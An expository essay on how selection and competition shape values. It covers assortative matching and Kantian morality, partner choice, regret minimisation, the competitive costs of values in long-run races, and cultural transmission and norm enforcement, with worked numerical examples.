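The results for hidden preferences mostly assume that people meet at random. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, dropped this assumption. Let π(x, y) be the material payoff of someone who does x while the partner does y. They consider people who maximise

u(x, y) = (1 − k) · π(x, y) + k · π(x, x)

The first term is the person's own payoff. The second is the payoff the person would get if the partner acted the same way. Alger and Weibull compare this second term to Kant's principle of acting only on rules one could want everybody to follow. A person with k = 0 is purely selfish, and a person with k = 1 is purely moral in this sense.

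Selection sets k equal to the degree to which agents with the same preference tend to meet each other, which Alger and Weibull call the *index of assortativity*, σ. It is the probability that a holder of the common preference meets another holder of it, minus the probability that a holder of a rare new preference meets a holder of the common one. When very few agents hold the new preference, σ is the chance that one of them meets another. For siblings who each inherit a preference from one parent at random, σ is ½, because a child with a rare preference almost certainly has only one parent who holds it, and each sibling has an even chance of inheriting from that parent.

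The equality follows from the payoff of a rare newcomer who does x in a population that does y. The newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and someone from the established population otherwise, so the newcomer's average payoff is

(1 − σ) · π(x, y) + σ · π(x, x)

This is the formula for u with σ in place of k. If established members have k = σ, they already do whatever would earn newcomers the most, so no rare newcomer can earn more than they do. If they do anything else, some newcomer can.

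In the *donation game*, each of two people can pay a cost of 1 to give the other a benefit of 3. Giving reduces a person's own payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, but if both give, each gains 2. Giving therefore changes u by

(1 − k) · (−1) + k · 2 = 3k − 1

which is positive when k is above ⅓. The material payoffs have the same threshold. Among people who never give, a rare giver averages 3σ − 1 while the others get 0. Among people who always give, a rare non-giver averages 3(1 − σ) while the others get 2. Between siblings, where σ is ½, givers gain 0.5 in a population of non-givers, and non-givers fall 0.5 behind in a population of givers. Between half-siblings, where σ is ¼, selection favours keeping the money.

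The review *Evolutionarily stable preferences* notes that biologists will recognise Hamilton's rule here, by which selection favours helping a relative if the benefit times the degree of relatedness exceeds the cost. A k of 0.4 and a k of 0.9 both lead to giving in the donation game, so it can't distinguish them, but a game with finer choices can. Suppose each partner chooses how much effort x to put into a project, at a cost of x²/2, and receives one unit per unit of total effort. Someone with morality k then contributes 1 + k, so every degree of morality leads to a different contribution, and only k = σ is stable.

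A similar calculation applies to sharing between rich and poor. Suppose luck gives one person 40 coins and another 10, and fitness rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that a coin matters more to the poor person than to the rich one. A rich person with k below ¼ gives nothing. At k = ½ the gift is about 6.7 coins, and at k = 1 it is 15, which leaves each person with 25. Selection here favours something close to a political value, a willingness to redistribute. How strong that willingness is depends on how likely the two people are to share their preferences.

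Morality in this sense differs from altruism, and can leave others worse off than selfishness would. Alger and Weibull describe a game in which two people earn something only if they choose different actions. The one who chooses A then gets 2 and the one who chooses B gets 1. In a country where everybody always chooses A, a selfish visitor chooses B to earn something, and an altruist also chooses B. A purely moral visitor asks what would be best if both people chose in the same way, and so tosses a coin to decide. The locals earn 2 when they meet the selfish visitor but only 1 on average when they meet the moral one.

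People can be matched with others like themselves without being related. In another of Alger and Weibull's examples, business students set up firms in pairs after graduation. If a class has 100 students, new teaching changes the ethics of 40 of them on average, and half of all graduates choose a classmate as partner, σ is about 0.2. That is too low for giving in the donation game, which would require the teaching to change more than 67 students on average. Going to the same school matters only because it makes partners more likely to have the same ethics.

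The same person may therefore be generous at home but drive hard bargains in the market, because the two settings match people differently. Alger and Weibull also consider people who can see which group a partner belongs to, but not the partner's preferences. New values usually start in one group, so people who hold them meet others who share them only within that group. Selection then favours some morality towards fellow members and none towards outsiders. Alger, Weibull and Lehmann (2020) extend the analysis to populations divided into groups, and find that people there act as if motivated by self-interest, a Kantian motive and a concern about the payoffs of other group members.

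### When people choose their partners

In all these models, agents cannot choose whom they meet, but people often leave bad partners and look for better ones. Wang and Wu let agents choose their partners. Partners can coordinate on any arrangement that both will keep to, including one that assigns roles by tossing a coin. A set of partnerships is stable if no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners and pair up with each other. Selection then favours preferences that earn higher average material payoffs in stable outcomes.

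Purely selfish people can fail because they may be unable to cooperate even with each other. In the donation game, two selfish partners earn nothing, while two people who care about their joint payoff earn 2 each. But people who care only about the joint payoff can fail too. Suppose two shepherds earn the most in total, 6, when one guards the flock and earns 1 while the other sleeps and earns 5. A shepherd who cares only about the total is content to guard every night for a partner who always sleeps, and sees no reason to leave, so the sleeper's preferences spread.

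Wang and Wu show that every fixed weighting of selfishness and joint payoff does badly in at least one game. They find two other combinations of these motives that do at least as well as any rival in every game they consider, as long as people can see each other's preferences.

One type is called *morally constrained selfish*. People of this type are satisfied only by efficient arrangements, and among those they prefer the one in which they earn the most. A shepherd of this type who always has to stand guard will leave, find another in the same position and agree to toss a coin each night to decide who stands guard. Each then averages 3. No pair can earn more than 6 in total, so once these shepherds average at least 3, no other type can average more than that.

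People with *parochial efficient* preferences care about the joint payoff only when their partner is of their own type. They pair up with each other and cooperate fully. When a shepherd loses by standing guard, another of the same type benefits, so the loss doesn't reduce the type's average payoff.

Morally constrained and parochial shepherds fare differently when preferences are hidden. Suppose people can see only labels, such as an accent or a badge, and know how common each preference is behind each label. A morally constrained shepherd who leaves a bad partnership and proposes a coin toss to a stranger may end up with someone who sleeps whatever the coin shows. That risk may keep the shepherd in the bad partnership, and a rival type can then do better. Parochial shepherds get no satisfaction from partnerships with other types, so they lose nothing by leaving one for a stranger who also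 turns out to be of another type. They keep leaving until the labels separate the types, and they still do at least as well as any rival.

The result depends on people being able to find new partners freely and having correct beliefs about what each label means. Under those conditions, selection could favour loyalty to one's own kind even when people can't see each other's preferences directly. But if two parochial types live side by side, the members of each cooperate among themselves and earn the same average payoff, so selection doesn't favour either type over the other.

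Selection can favour wider sympathies under other assumptions. Wang and Wu report that Avataneo (2026) also lets people's preferences depend on their partner's type, and finds that selection favours universalism when people are unlikely to interact with the same partner again and particularism when they are likely to.

### One preference for many games

People bring the same character to many situations, so a preference that helps them in one may harm them in another. *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games* (Güth and Napel, 2006) argues that which preferences are stable depends on the mix of games people play. *Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2007) models people who play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse the offer, with the same preferences in each. A strong taste for reciprocity evolved, but little concern for equality as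 such.

In the coin example, readiness to punish a low offer gains a responder three coins when others can see it, and doesn't affect what a dictator earns. But if the same concern for equality that made people refuse low offers also made them give away four coins as dictators, they would gain three coins each time they were responders and lose four each time they were dictators. They would come out ahead only if they were responders more than four times for every three times they were dictators. Berninghaus and colleagues likewise find that when the two motives are linked, their long-run levels depend on how often people play each game.

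In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) tested general ways of choosing across thousands of randomly generated games. Each game had two players, two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 10. Some agents cared about their own payoff, some about the sum of both payoffs and some about their lead over the other player. Others tried to minimise regret, the difference between what they got and the best they could have got given what the other player did. Half of the types of agent assumed that the other player was equally likely to take either action. The other half had no definite expectation and chose the action whose worst possible result was least bad, judged by what they cared about.

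Suppose a safe action always pays 3, while a risky one pays 10 if the other player also takes the risk and 2 otherwise. A cautious agent, who maximises its worst possible payoff, plays safe. An agent who minimises regret takes the risk, because it can miss out on at most 1, while playing safe could mean missing out on 7. Two regret minimisers therefore earn 10 each and two cautious agents earn 3 each, but a regret minimiser who meets a cautious agent earns only 2.

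Regret minimisers did better across the random games. The table gives the average payoffs of agents without definite expectations when they met a regret minimiser.

| What the agent cares about | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Regret | 6.63 |
| Own payoff | 6.46 |
| Sum of both payoffs | 6.28 |
| Lead over the other player | 5.94 |

Galeazzi and Franke prove that if no agents have definite expectations, only a preference for minimising regret is evolutionarily stable. When agents do assign probabilities, minimising expected regret and maximising expected payoff lead to the same choices. In one simulation, agents lacked definite expectations only 1% of the time. Minimising regret was still the only stable preference, but regret minimisers averaged a payoff of 6.634, against 6.633 for payoff maximisers. If payoffs translated directly into growth, the ratio of regret minimisers to payoff maximisers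 would rise by only about 16% over a thousand generations, and chance could easily hide that change.

Minimising regret is also more a way of pursuing a goal than a goal in itself, so it is closer to a general trait than altruism or loyalty is. A missionary and a miser could both do it. The altruistic and competitive types, by contrast, changed what agents wanted for themselves and others. Both did worse on average than payoff maximisers, although either could do well in particular games.

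### Commitments without the preferences

The argument for neutrality relied on the assumption that agents with any values can use the same means. The coin example seems to refute this, since selfish responders cannot get four coins by planning better, only by being the kind of person who would refuse an offer of one. But selfish agents may have other ways to commit themselves. Heifetz and colleagues point out that, by the same mathematics, players can almost always gain by hiring a delegate whose preferences differ from their own. Alger and Weibull mention the familiar case of a firm that competes with a few rivals. Even if its owners care only about profit, the firm earns more when its manager's contract rewards sales as well as profit and the rivals know this.

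A selfish trader, or one saving for a cathedral, could similarly hire a lawyer famous for never settling. Where people can make binding contracts or appoint such agents, selection favours the ability to make believable commitments, which is useful under almost any values. Otherwise, it acts on the preferences themselves.

Delegates don't explain generosity between strangers whose preferences are hidden, because the advantage there comes from who meets whom. But a community devoted to building a cathedral could adopt a rule of giving in every encounter. If its members met each other often enough, it would grow as fast as a community whose members gave out of conviction, provided they kept the rule even when nobody was watching and breaking it would have saved them money.

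## Values that cost their holders influence

The cathedral builders' goal left them free to adopt any useful rule, so they could give to every stranger without believing in generosity. But a community that abhors slavery will not copy a rival that grows rich from it, however well the community understands the rival's methods. Its values have a *competitive cost*, which is the influence an agent loses because of what it values. If such costs are large and lasting, selection favours some values over others, even among capable agents.

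A value can keep its influence even when the people who hold it are weak. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished a value from the labour that serves it. Parents who hire a guard to protect the children they love don't need to be able to fight, because the guard supplies the strength. So people's values could keep their influence even if machines one day outdo people at nearly every job. Those values would lose influence only if holding them made the hired labour less effective.

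### Races that everyone would rather avoid

Carlsmith also thinks that people confuse two complaints about competition. In an arms race, each of two states builds a huge arsenal because it fears the other, although both would prefer small ones. The race makes both poorer, but it needn't favour either side's values, and both have a reason to negotiate. In other contests, one side falls behind because of its values, and the side that gains has no reason to stop.

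Wei Dai, who had questioned Christiano's essay on strategy-stealing, later described a simple race between two players. Each owns half of one galaxy and competes for a second. Each burns part of its half on the effort, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to what they burned. A player who burns a while its rival burns b ends up with

0.5 − a + a / (a + b)

If both want as much as possible, each burns 0.25 and ends up with 0.75. Both would welcome a treaty to burn almost nothing, since each would then end up with nearly 1.

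Now suppose that one player resembles the Locusts in Shulman's example, who want only to claim new territory as fast as they can. It burns its whole half. The other player's best reply is to burn about 0.21, which leaves it with about 0.59 in total, while the expander has 0.71. The expander would have had 0.75 if it had been more moderate, but selection depends on shares, and the expander now holds 55% of what remains instead of 50%. The other player could keep its share at half by burning everything too, but it would then have only 0.5. A treaty doesn't help, because the expander doesn't regard the burning as waste.

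The result depends on how much burning extra fuel helps. Some who disagreed with Dai thought that a tiny fraction of a galaxy's resources could send out huge numbers of probes at close to the speed of light, so burning more would gain almost nothing. If burning more than 0.01 gained nothing, the ordinary player would burn 0.01, take half of the second galaxy and finish with 0.99, while the expander would finish with 0.5. Dai answered that a side could use the extra resources to send more ships instead of faster ones.

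Hardly anyone wants only growth. Carlsmith thinks selection also acts on smaller differences in values, so agents who come to enjoy growth a little for its own sake may gain influence relative to those who see it purely as a means.

### Forbidden means and fragile ends

More familiar values can also hold agents back. Some people refuse to lie, steal or break promises, even when their rivals do. Others would consider any action in principle, but find that the most effective strategy involves so much suffering or tyranny that winning that way would defeat their purpose. Carlsmith doubts that the success of liberal societies rules out such a disadvantage. A century or so of evidence covers only a few of the possible political arrangements, and some of the others might be more competitive and much nastier.

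How much a moral rule disadvantages people depends partly on who knows they follow it. A merchant who never lies loses the sales that a lie would have won. If his customers know this, he may more than make up for the loss, because they don't have to inspect his goods. Among strangers he loses the sales and gains nothing. Honesty is like vengefulness in this respect, which made people richer only when others could recognise it.

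Some values also require their holders to protect something fragile. People who care about living people have to feed and shelter them, while a rival who cares only about stone monuments can build them later. Finnveden, who sorted the objections to strategy-stealing, adds that holders of some values must also keep people alive and sane if only future humans can work out what is worth doing with resources.

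Values may also differ in how easily they spread by argument, or in how well an institution can serve them. A church can reward priests for making converts much more easily than for making people wise, because it can count converts.

Finally, groups can lose influence by thinking carefully about what they do. Suppose two groups grow by using a strategy that causes great suffering, and both would abandon it if they knew. If only one investigates, it will stop while the other keeps growing. The first group has lost influence by learning the truth, although it is glad to know it. Groups that stop to reflect may also lose a race for unclaimed territory to groups that set off immediately.

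Carlsmith concedes that this way of finding failures is a little unfair, because he can choose the rival. For any scruple, one can imagine an otherwise identical agent that lacks it, so selection cannot be neutral between all possible values. But a cruel agent may have its own code of honour, or something fragile of its own to protect, and then it has no advantage in that respect. Whether selection works against kindness in practice depends on which rivals arise, and we cannot learn that by listing the ones we can imagine.

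### Threats and free riders

Christiano cites Taylor's proof that a large coalition can keep its share, but the proof requires the total to be fixed. Dai objects that the total isn't fixed in reality, since a war can destroy what people are fighting over.

He illustrates the objection with a game, which we can imagine as a struggle between moderates and zealots for a kingdom. The moderates value their own victory at 3, a zealot victory at 2 and the ruin of the kingdom at 0. The zealots value their own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. The moderates move first, and can attack, wait or surrender. An attack has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of ruining the kingdom. If the moderates wait, the zealots get the same choice, and if both wait, each side has an even chance of winning.

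Given the choice, the zealots would attack, because attacking gives them a 60% chance of 3, which is worth 1.8, while waiting is worth only 1.5. The moderates can foresee this, so waiting is worth 1.2 to them. Attacking is worth 1.8 to them and surrendering is worth 2, so they surrender.

The moderates had the same weapons as the zealots and the first move, but they lost because they found a zealot victory tolerable. They would have attacked if they had valued that outcome at less than 1.8. Appointing a general who hates the zealots, as a firm might hire an aggressive manager, would not help, because he would attack at once and the moderates prefer surrendering to attacking.

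Nothing is destroyed in this game, so the two sides don't both want to escape it. Dai uses the game to answer people who expect future powers to negotiate their way out of wasteful conflict. They may well do so, but the terms will favour whoever is less afraid of ruin, and more cautious agents can't become less afraid without changing what they care about. His opponents reply that, for people who care mostly about resources in the distant future, the total amount of those resources is nearly fixed, apart from a few possible catastrophes.

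Finnveden points to a problem that arises even without threats. Everyone benefits when somebody prevents a catastrophe, but small groups have less reason to contribute. Suppose one group holds 99% of all resources and spends a hundredth of them each year on keeping the world safe, while a group with the other 1% spends nothing on it. If the two otherwise grow equally fast, the small group will hold about 61% of all resources after 500 years. The large group can't stop spending too, because then nobody would keep the world safe.

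### One-off and compounding costs

The safety spending is so damaging because it recurs, as the forest lovers' yearly spending did. Suppose an agent loses a fraction c of its resources at the start and afterwards grows at a rate that is lower than its rival's by g. After t years, the ratio of its resources to the rival's is the original ratio multiplied by

(1 − c) · e^(−gt)

The first factor stays the same forever, while the second keeps shrinking.

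| Competitive cost | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off loss of 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| One-off loss of 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Growth slower by 0.01 percentage points a year | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Growth slower by 0.1 percentage points a year | 0.90 | 0.37 | about 1/22,000 |

If one of two equally rich societies gives away half its wealth once, for moral reasons, and the other's morals slow its annual growth by a tenth of a percentage point, the first will be richer after about 700 years. Historians would probably notice only the one-time sacrifice.

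The same value can cause either a one-off loss or a compounding one. Suppose a fund of 100 grows at 5% a year and has to support a village. If the village needs 1 a year forever, the fund outgrows the expense and settles at about 80% of the size it would otherwise have had, a one-off loss of 20%. But if the village grows with the fund and takes 1% of it every year, the loss compounds. Someone committed to looking after certain people can therefore stay in the competition, but someone who wants to look after as many people as they can afford has to wait until the competition is over.

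No economy could grow for 10,000 years at anything like modern rates, since even 1% a year would multiply it by more than 10⁴³. But selection doesn't need growth. Even if the economy's size is fixed, a faster-multiplying group will keep gaining share if it can take what a slower one holds. The slower group keeps its share only if it can prevent this.

### The cost of faithful successors

Christiano argued that capable agents would avoid most recurring drains on their resources by waiting to pursue their values. A contributor to the forum LessWrong has argued that waiting also takes effort. Agents who love pleasure can match agents who love hard work by enjoying themselves later, but only if their later selves and successors still love pleasure, which they must work to ensure. An agent who is happy for any successor to have power can skip that work.

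To protect their values, people already give up wealth or knowledge that could bring them influence. Some give money away while they are young because they fear they will stop wanting to, and some religious people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith. States face the same choice on a larger scale when they found colonies. Many colonies broke with their founders, but some became very powerful, and the founding countries shaped the world through them.

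In a hypothetical example, a strict religious order inspects each new house so thoroughly that the order grows by only half in each generation, but every house keeps the founder's rule. A lax order doubles in each generation, but 10% of the houses that had kept the rule abandon it. After ten generations, the strict order has about 58 houses for each one it began with. The lax order has 1,024, of which about 357 still keep the rule. The rule has therefore spread further in the lax order, even though most of that order's houses no longer follow it.

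The rule would do better in the strict order, however, if more than a quarter of the faithful houses defected in each generation, or if all the land were taken. If the lax order could then grow by only 5% per generation while the strict order kept the same number of houses, 10% defection would shrink the number of faithful lax houses by 5.5% per generation. The LessWrong contributor similarly expects selection to favour looser control where there is new territory or a new class of inventions to exploit, and tighter control elsewhere. New territory also makes inspection harder, because nobody knows how successors will behave there.

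Selection of this kind favours tolerance of change rather than any particular goal. But a lineage that tolerates change soon contains many different goals, and selection can then act on the differences between them. Selection would therefore indirectly favour some goals over others, even if every founder began with a goal whose pursuit could be postponed.

Much depends on how easily values can be copied accurately. If machines could check their goals against stored copies, as Shulman supposed, they might preserve those goals using almost no resources. The LessWrong contributor replies that competitive agents will want successors with better designs, not just exact copies, and that a redesigned agent may use an unchanged component differently. Monks can preserve every word of their founder's rule and still come to read it differently. The contributor adds that the societies which try hardest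 to prevent changes in values are not today's most powerful, but this is weak evidence, since authoritarian governments may be weak for other reasons. The contributor claims only that there is at least a 30% chance that competition will continue to shape values indefinitely.

### Wanting descendants for their own sake

Hanson (2021), in *On Evolved Values*, predicts that enough further selection through such competition would produce descendants who know that they value having more descendants, and who want everything else as a means to that. Selection favours creatures that do whatever produces more descendants in the long run. Humans do this through a jumble of habits and desires that they barely understand, and that worked in the environments that produced them. Hanson expects a simple, abstract goal to guide action better when environments change.

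Hanson thinks that this holds for artificial as well as biological descendants, and under almost any institutions. If mobs punish people who break their norms, selection will favour people who please mobs. If a democratic world government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour those who can influence it. He applies the same reasoning to culture. Someone's actions may make the colour purple more popular, but purple will eventually decline if the habits that led them to promote it leave fewer imitators than rival habits do. They may therefore be wrong to think that their own way of life is winning. Similarly, people who build bridges for everybody to the detriment of their own lineage may leave a future with fewer bridge-builders.

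A reader pointed out in reply that human cultures have varied much more widely than human genes, and have changed faster than genetic evolution can explain. This counts against the idea that genes fix people's values. It is weaker evidence against Hanson's prediction, which is about whole packages of genes and culture over a very long time.

Another objection, based on the argument for neutrality, is that the cathedral builders also want many loyal descendants, as a means of getting the cathedral built. As long as they keep postponing the work, selection doesn't favour people who want descendants for their own sake over them. But if the competition never ends, the cathedral builders can only avoid losing influence by never building the cathedral.

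A goal that nobody ever acts on may also disappear. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, compares such goals to the feet that whales lost once they had no use for them. If an error changes a goal that its holders are pursuing, it also changes their behaviour, and selection may remove it. But an error in a goal that nobody has acted on for a million years has no effect, so similar errors can accumulate. The neutrality argument therefore holds only if goals are copied extremely faithfully or the competition ends within a reasonable time.

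Hanson qualified his argument on the day he published it, saying that competition might have several equilibria and that in some of them the way to have the most descendants might also serve other values. But he thought the right conditions would be hard to maintain for long.

### Competition without a single winner

Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, doubts that harsh competition makes all competitors alike. Plankton compete fiercely for light in a nearly uniform ocean, yet no single species has displaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others benefit from specialising in exploiting or resisting it, and its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this *frequency-dependent selection*, because a variant's fitness depends on how common it is.

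Millidge also argues that competition produced our better values, and disputes the idea that they are luxuries it would remove. Groups that cooperate defeat individuals who don't, and affection, anger at cheats and a sense of justice all help to keep groups together. He lists conditions for this, including roughly equal power, a chance to gain from trade, and the ability to remember who cheated. Another condition, which bears directly on Hanson's prediction, is that rules like "do not steal" are useful because nobody can calculate, case by case, whether a theft would benefit the thief in the long run. If such calculation stays difficult, creatures who sincerely follow these rules could do better than those who try to work out what would maximise their descendants. If it becomes easy, Millidge expects agents to go on cooperating but to stop having values in the sense that moral philosophers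 discuss.

A reader of the talk replied that cooperation has mostly developed among humans of similar power, and that our treatment of other animals is not encouraging. This fits the condition about equal power, and suggests that the values that competition supports may protect only those who can reward or resist us.

Competitiveness may not even form a single scale. Carlsmith gives the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla in the water and loses to it on land. Ideology A could also beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. If two of them fight first and the winner then fights the third, the third always wins. For example, if A and B begin, A wins and then loses to C. An observer who saw only the end could easily credit the winner's values, although the order of the fights decided which ideology won.

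### Whether selection could end

Assadi uses the term *evolutionary future* for a future that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen, though not necessarily a bad one. His historical example is the spread of agriculture, which humanity never chose over foraging and had no means of choosing. Farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win territorial conflicts with hunter-gatherers. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming, even though early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease.

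According to Assadi, people could avoid an evolutionary future in three ways. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Failing that, states or other powers could coordinate closely enough to ban them by agreement. And even without agreement, defence might be so much easier than attack that each group could ignore its competitors. Assuming that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three are missing, its probability is at least

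P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts each of these at 50% must accept a probability of at least 12.5%. Putting each at 20% would bring this minimum below 1%, but that means being 80% confident in each safeguard even after the earlier ones have failed. These figures ignore the chance that humanity dies out first. Assadi wants to show how confident one must be to dismiss the possibility, and doesn't defend any particular estimate.

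There has never been a world government, although political units have grown. One could arise by consent or by conquest. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and that a similar leap could take a country from 15% to 95%. But the government would also have to last. If it collapsed after a million years, competition could still shape most of the future. Competition might also continue inside such a government, as Hanson's example of people selected for winning a government's favour suggests.

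Coordination can succeed without a ruler. In the 1970s, the fishermen of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one spot each day, so that everybody got a turn at the best ones. They enforced this system themselves. Larger bargains can fail because neither side can prove how strong it is, or because neither can commit itself to keeping the bargain. If two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed land accordingly, but the first country might then use its larger share to demand more. Assadi discusses possible remedies, such as large deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks a treaty. These could stop an arms race, but they wouldn't satisfy agents who want only to expand, so the others would have to prevent such agents from arising or restrain them while they were still weak.

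Distance can give defenders an advantage. The hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life long after farmers had taken over most good land elsewhere, because nobody with better weapons could reach them. Distance might also protect groups in space. One participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's talk thought there was about an 80% chance that defence will be easier there, since attackers have to move their forces across enormous distances. He acknowledged, though, that the most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an attack. A strong defence also protects everybody, including those who use their territory to cause suffering. And groups whose values reduce their influence would have to reach safety first, which means competing hard and spending little until they get there.

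Modern life may make selection look weaker than it is. Assadi considers it a disadvantage for a country to restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, yet many countries do so and survive. He suggests that technology has been changing too quickly for selection to remove such practices, because what helps a country in one century may not help it in the next. If technology eventually stops advancing, even a small disadvantage will have time to compound.

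Attempts to end selection are also dangerous. A world government could become a tyranny, and its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. Hanson fears that a civilisation which suppresses competition will slowly rot, and he doesn't think that preserving our present values is worth that risk. Assadi adds that, to the extent that competition has determined the course of history, ending it seems more necessary, but people have less reason to think that their own decisions could control it.

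## How ideologies spread and enforce themselves

A value that leaves its holders with less wealth or fewer children can still become more common if it gains holders faster than it loses them. A celibate monk has no descendants, but he may teach a thousand boys, some of whom may become monks. *Cultural evolution* is change in the frequency of socially learned ideas and practices. It can favour an ideology that doesn't benefit its believers, because people learn from others besides their parents.

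Biologists classify the transmission of knowledge by whether it passes from parents to children, from prominent people and established practices to everybody else, or between peers (Gintis, 2001, *The Puzzle of Prosociality*). Only learning from parents ties an ideology's success to the number of children its believers raise.

### Children who stay and strangers who join

Suppose a sect makes up 0.1% of a population and doubles every 20 years, while the number of other people stays the same. To equal the rest, the sect has to become 999 times as large, which takes about ten doublings, or 200 years. After a century it is still only about 3% of the population and easy to overlook.

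A sect grows at this speed only if it keeps its children. If half of all children are girls and everyone survives to adulthood, a sect that wins no converts multiplies each generation by

(children per woman / 2) × share of children who stay

The table applies this to a sect that starts with 1,000 members and has a new generation every 25 years.

| Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth factor per generation | Members after 200 years |
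|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 2 | 256,000 |
| 4 | 75% | 1.5 | about 25,600 |
| 4 | 50% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.8 | about 170 |
| 6 | 50% | 1.5 | about 25,600 |

A sect whose women have four children each doesn't grow if half of those children leave. A separate language or a ban on outside schools can help keep children in the sect, and so can matter as much as a rule in favour of large families. Neither the language nor the ban has to be connected to what the sect believes about God. If children partly inherit the wish for a large family, those who leave could spread that wish through the rest of the population without spreading the sect's doctrine.

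Conversion can make an ideology grow even though its believers have few children. Suppose believing couples raise an average of 1.4 children, all of whom keep the ideology, while other couples raise 2. Each believer also converts 0.4 people in a lifetime when almost everyone they meet is an outsider, and fewer as outsiders become scarce. While the ideology is rare, 100 believers leave 70 children and 40 converts, so the number of believers grows by 10% per generation.

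The ideology's share of the population keeps rising even when outsiders are scarce. When nearly everyone believes, every 100 believers are replaced by about 70 in the next generation, while every 100 outsiders are replaced by about 60, because believers convert the other 40. Eventually everyone believes, and the population then shrinks by 30% every generation.

### Copying the successful and the majority

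People often can't tell why somebody succeeds, so they also copy traits that didn't cause the success. An ideology can spread this way even if it merely accompanies success. *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms* (Cofnas, 2018) repeats the example of men who shaved their heads because the basketball player Michael Jordan did, though his shaved head didn't make him good at basketball. Similarly, a poor country might copy a rich one's constitution and religion even though the rich country owed its wealth to its ports.

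Copying the successful can also destroy habits that help everyone. If only some members of a group pay into a common fund, the others end up richer, and people who copy the richest stop paying. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) reports experiments in which this kind of copying often reduced cooperation.

Copying the majority has a different effect. Suppose every child in a village asks three random adults whether to worship the sun or the moon, and follows the majority of the three. If 60% of adults worship the sun, 65% of the next generation will, then 72%, and 97% after five generations. In a village that starts with 40% sun worshippers, moon worship takes over just as quickly. Neither god has any advantage, and the villages can stay different even if a few people move between them, because the migrants' children will mostly follow their neighbours.

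This kind of conformity could preserve almost any ideology that once became common. But Smith considers the evidence for it rather weak, particularly for cooperation. When participants in experiments do copy others, they tend to look at who earns the most.

### Why people go on learning harmful values

Rogers (1988), in *Does biology constrain culture*, sets out an argument that learned behaviour should tend to increase people's fitness. If it tended to reduce fitness, the argument goes, natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture.

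The argument applies to culture as a whole, so many parts of a culture can still be harmful. Suppose a child who copies the elders gains 10 units of fitness from their skills and loses 2 from their taboos, for a net gain of 8. A more critical child could avoid the taboos, but if working out which customs are useless uses up 3 units, that child gains only 7.

Scrutiny may well use up this much. The anthropologist Robert Boyd's book *A Different Kind of Animal* emphasises blind imitation over intelligent design, according to the review *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*. On this view, people become better adapted to their surroundings largely without working out better solutions. For example, a cook who skips a seemingly pointless step in preparing a poisonous root may make her family ill. Smith replies that people copy selectively, and that if blind copying did enough harm, selection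 would favour more discerning ways of learning. For that to happen with the figures above, scrutiny would have to use up less than 2 units.

Sripada and Stich (2004), in *Evolution, culture, and the irrationality of the emotions*, argue that the values people acquire will often reduce their fitness. They call a person's mentally represented norms, goals and values a *value structure*, and trace its contents to genes, the environment and culture. They argue that each source can supply harmful contents, citing examples from attitudes toward violence, food taboos and psychopathology.

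Emotions make people act on these values. Sripada and Stich discuss a theory that people are born ready to feel anger at a demeaning offence against themselves or those close to them, but have to learn from the people around them what counts as one. A man who has learned that a certain remark is a grave insult feels real anger when he hears it, and he may die in a fight that nobody from a neighbouring community would have started over the same remark.

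Sripada and Stich use "irrational" to mean bad for the reproduction of a person and their relatives, so an irrational value could still make people happy. The man in the fight also need not be mistaken about any facts, since he may know exactly how dangerous fighting is and still prefer to defend his honour.

### Punishment can preserve any norm

A *norm* is a standard of behaviour that members of a group share and expect each other to follow. Boyd and Richerson (1992), in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, explained how punishment can sustain a norm regardless of what it requires. If people lose 1 by obeying and expect to lose 3 through punishment if they don't, they are better off by 2 when they obey.

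A village of ten people might have one of two norms. The first requires everybody to help dig an irrigation ditch. Each person who digs loses 1 and gives all ten villagers 0.5 each, so if everyone digs, each gains 5 and loses 1. The second requires everybody to wear a black hat, which loses the wearer 1 and benefits no one. Without punishment, a selfish villager would neither dig nor buy a hat. If the others shun offenders, and each offender loses 3 by being shunned, everybody will obey whichever norm the village has. Each villager ends up with 4 under the first norm and loses 1 under the second.

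Somebody still has to punish offenders, and Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe why people might leave it to others. Punishing benefits everyone but hurts the punisher, so people can do better by obeying the norm without enforcing it. Suppose each villager who shuns an offender loses 0.2 in trade. A villager who digs but never shuns anybody keeps that 0.2 and still gets to use the ditch. If such villagers become common, people stop punishing offenders, and then they stop digging too.

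The norm can prevent this by making leniency an offence. Villagers then have to shun both anyone who doesn't dig and anyone who keeps trading with an offender. A villager who spares an offender saves 0.2 but then loses 3.

Punishers also lose little when people seldom break the norm. A villager who digs loses 1 every year, but a punisher loses nothing in a year without offences. If an offence occurs once in twenty years, a punisher loses an average of 0.01 a year. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues used this difference in *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003) to explain how punishment could survive in larger groups than unconditional cooperation could. Henrich and Boyd argued that when punishers lose so little, a weak tendency to copy the majority would be enough to preserve punishment.

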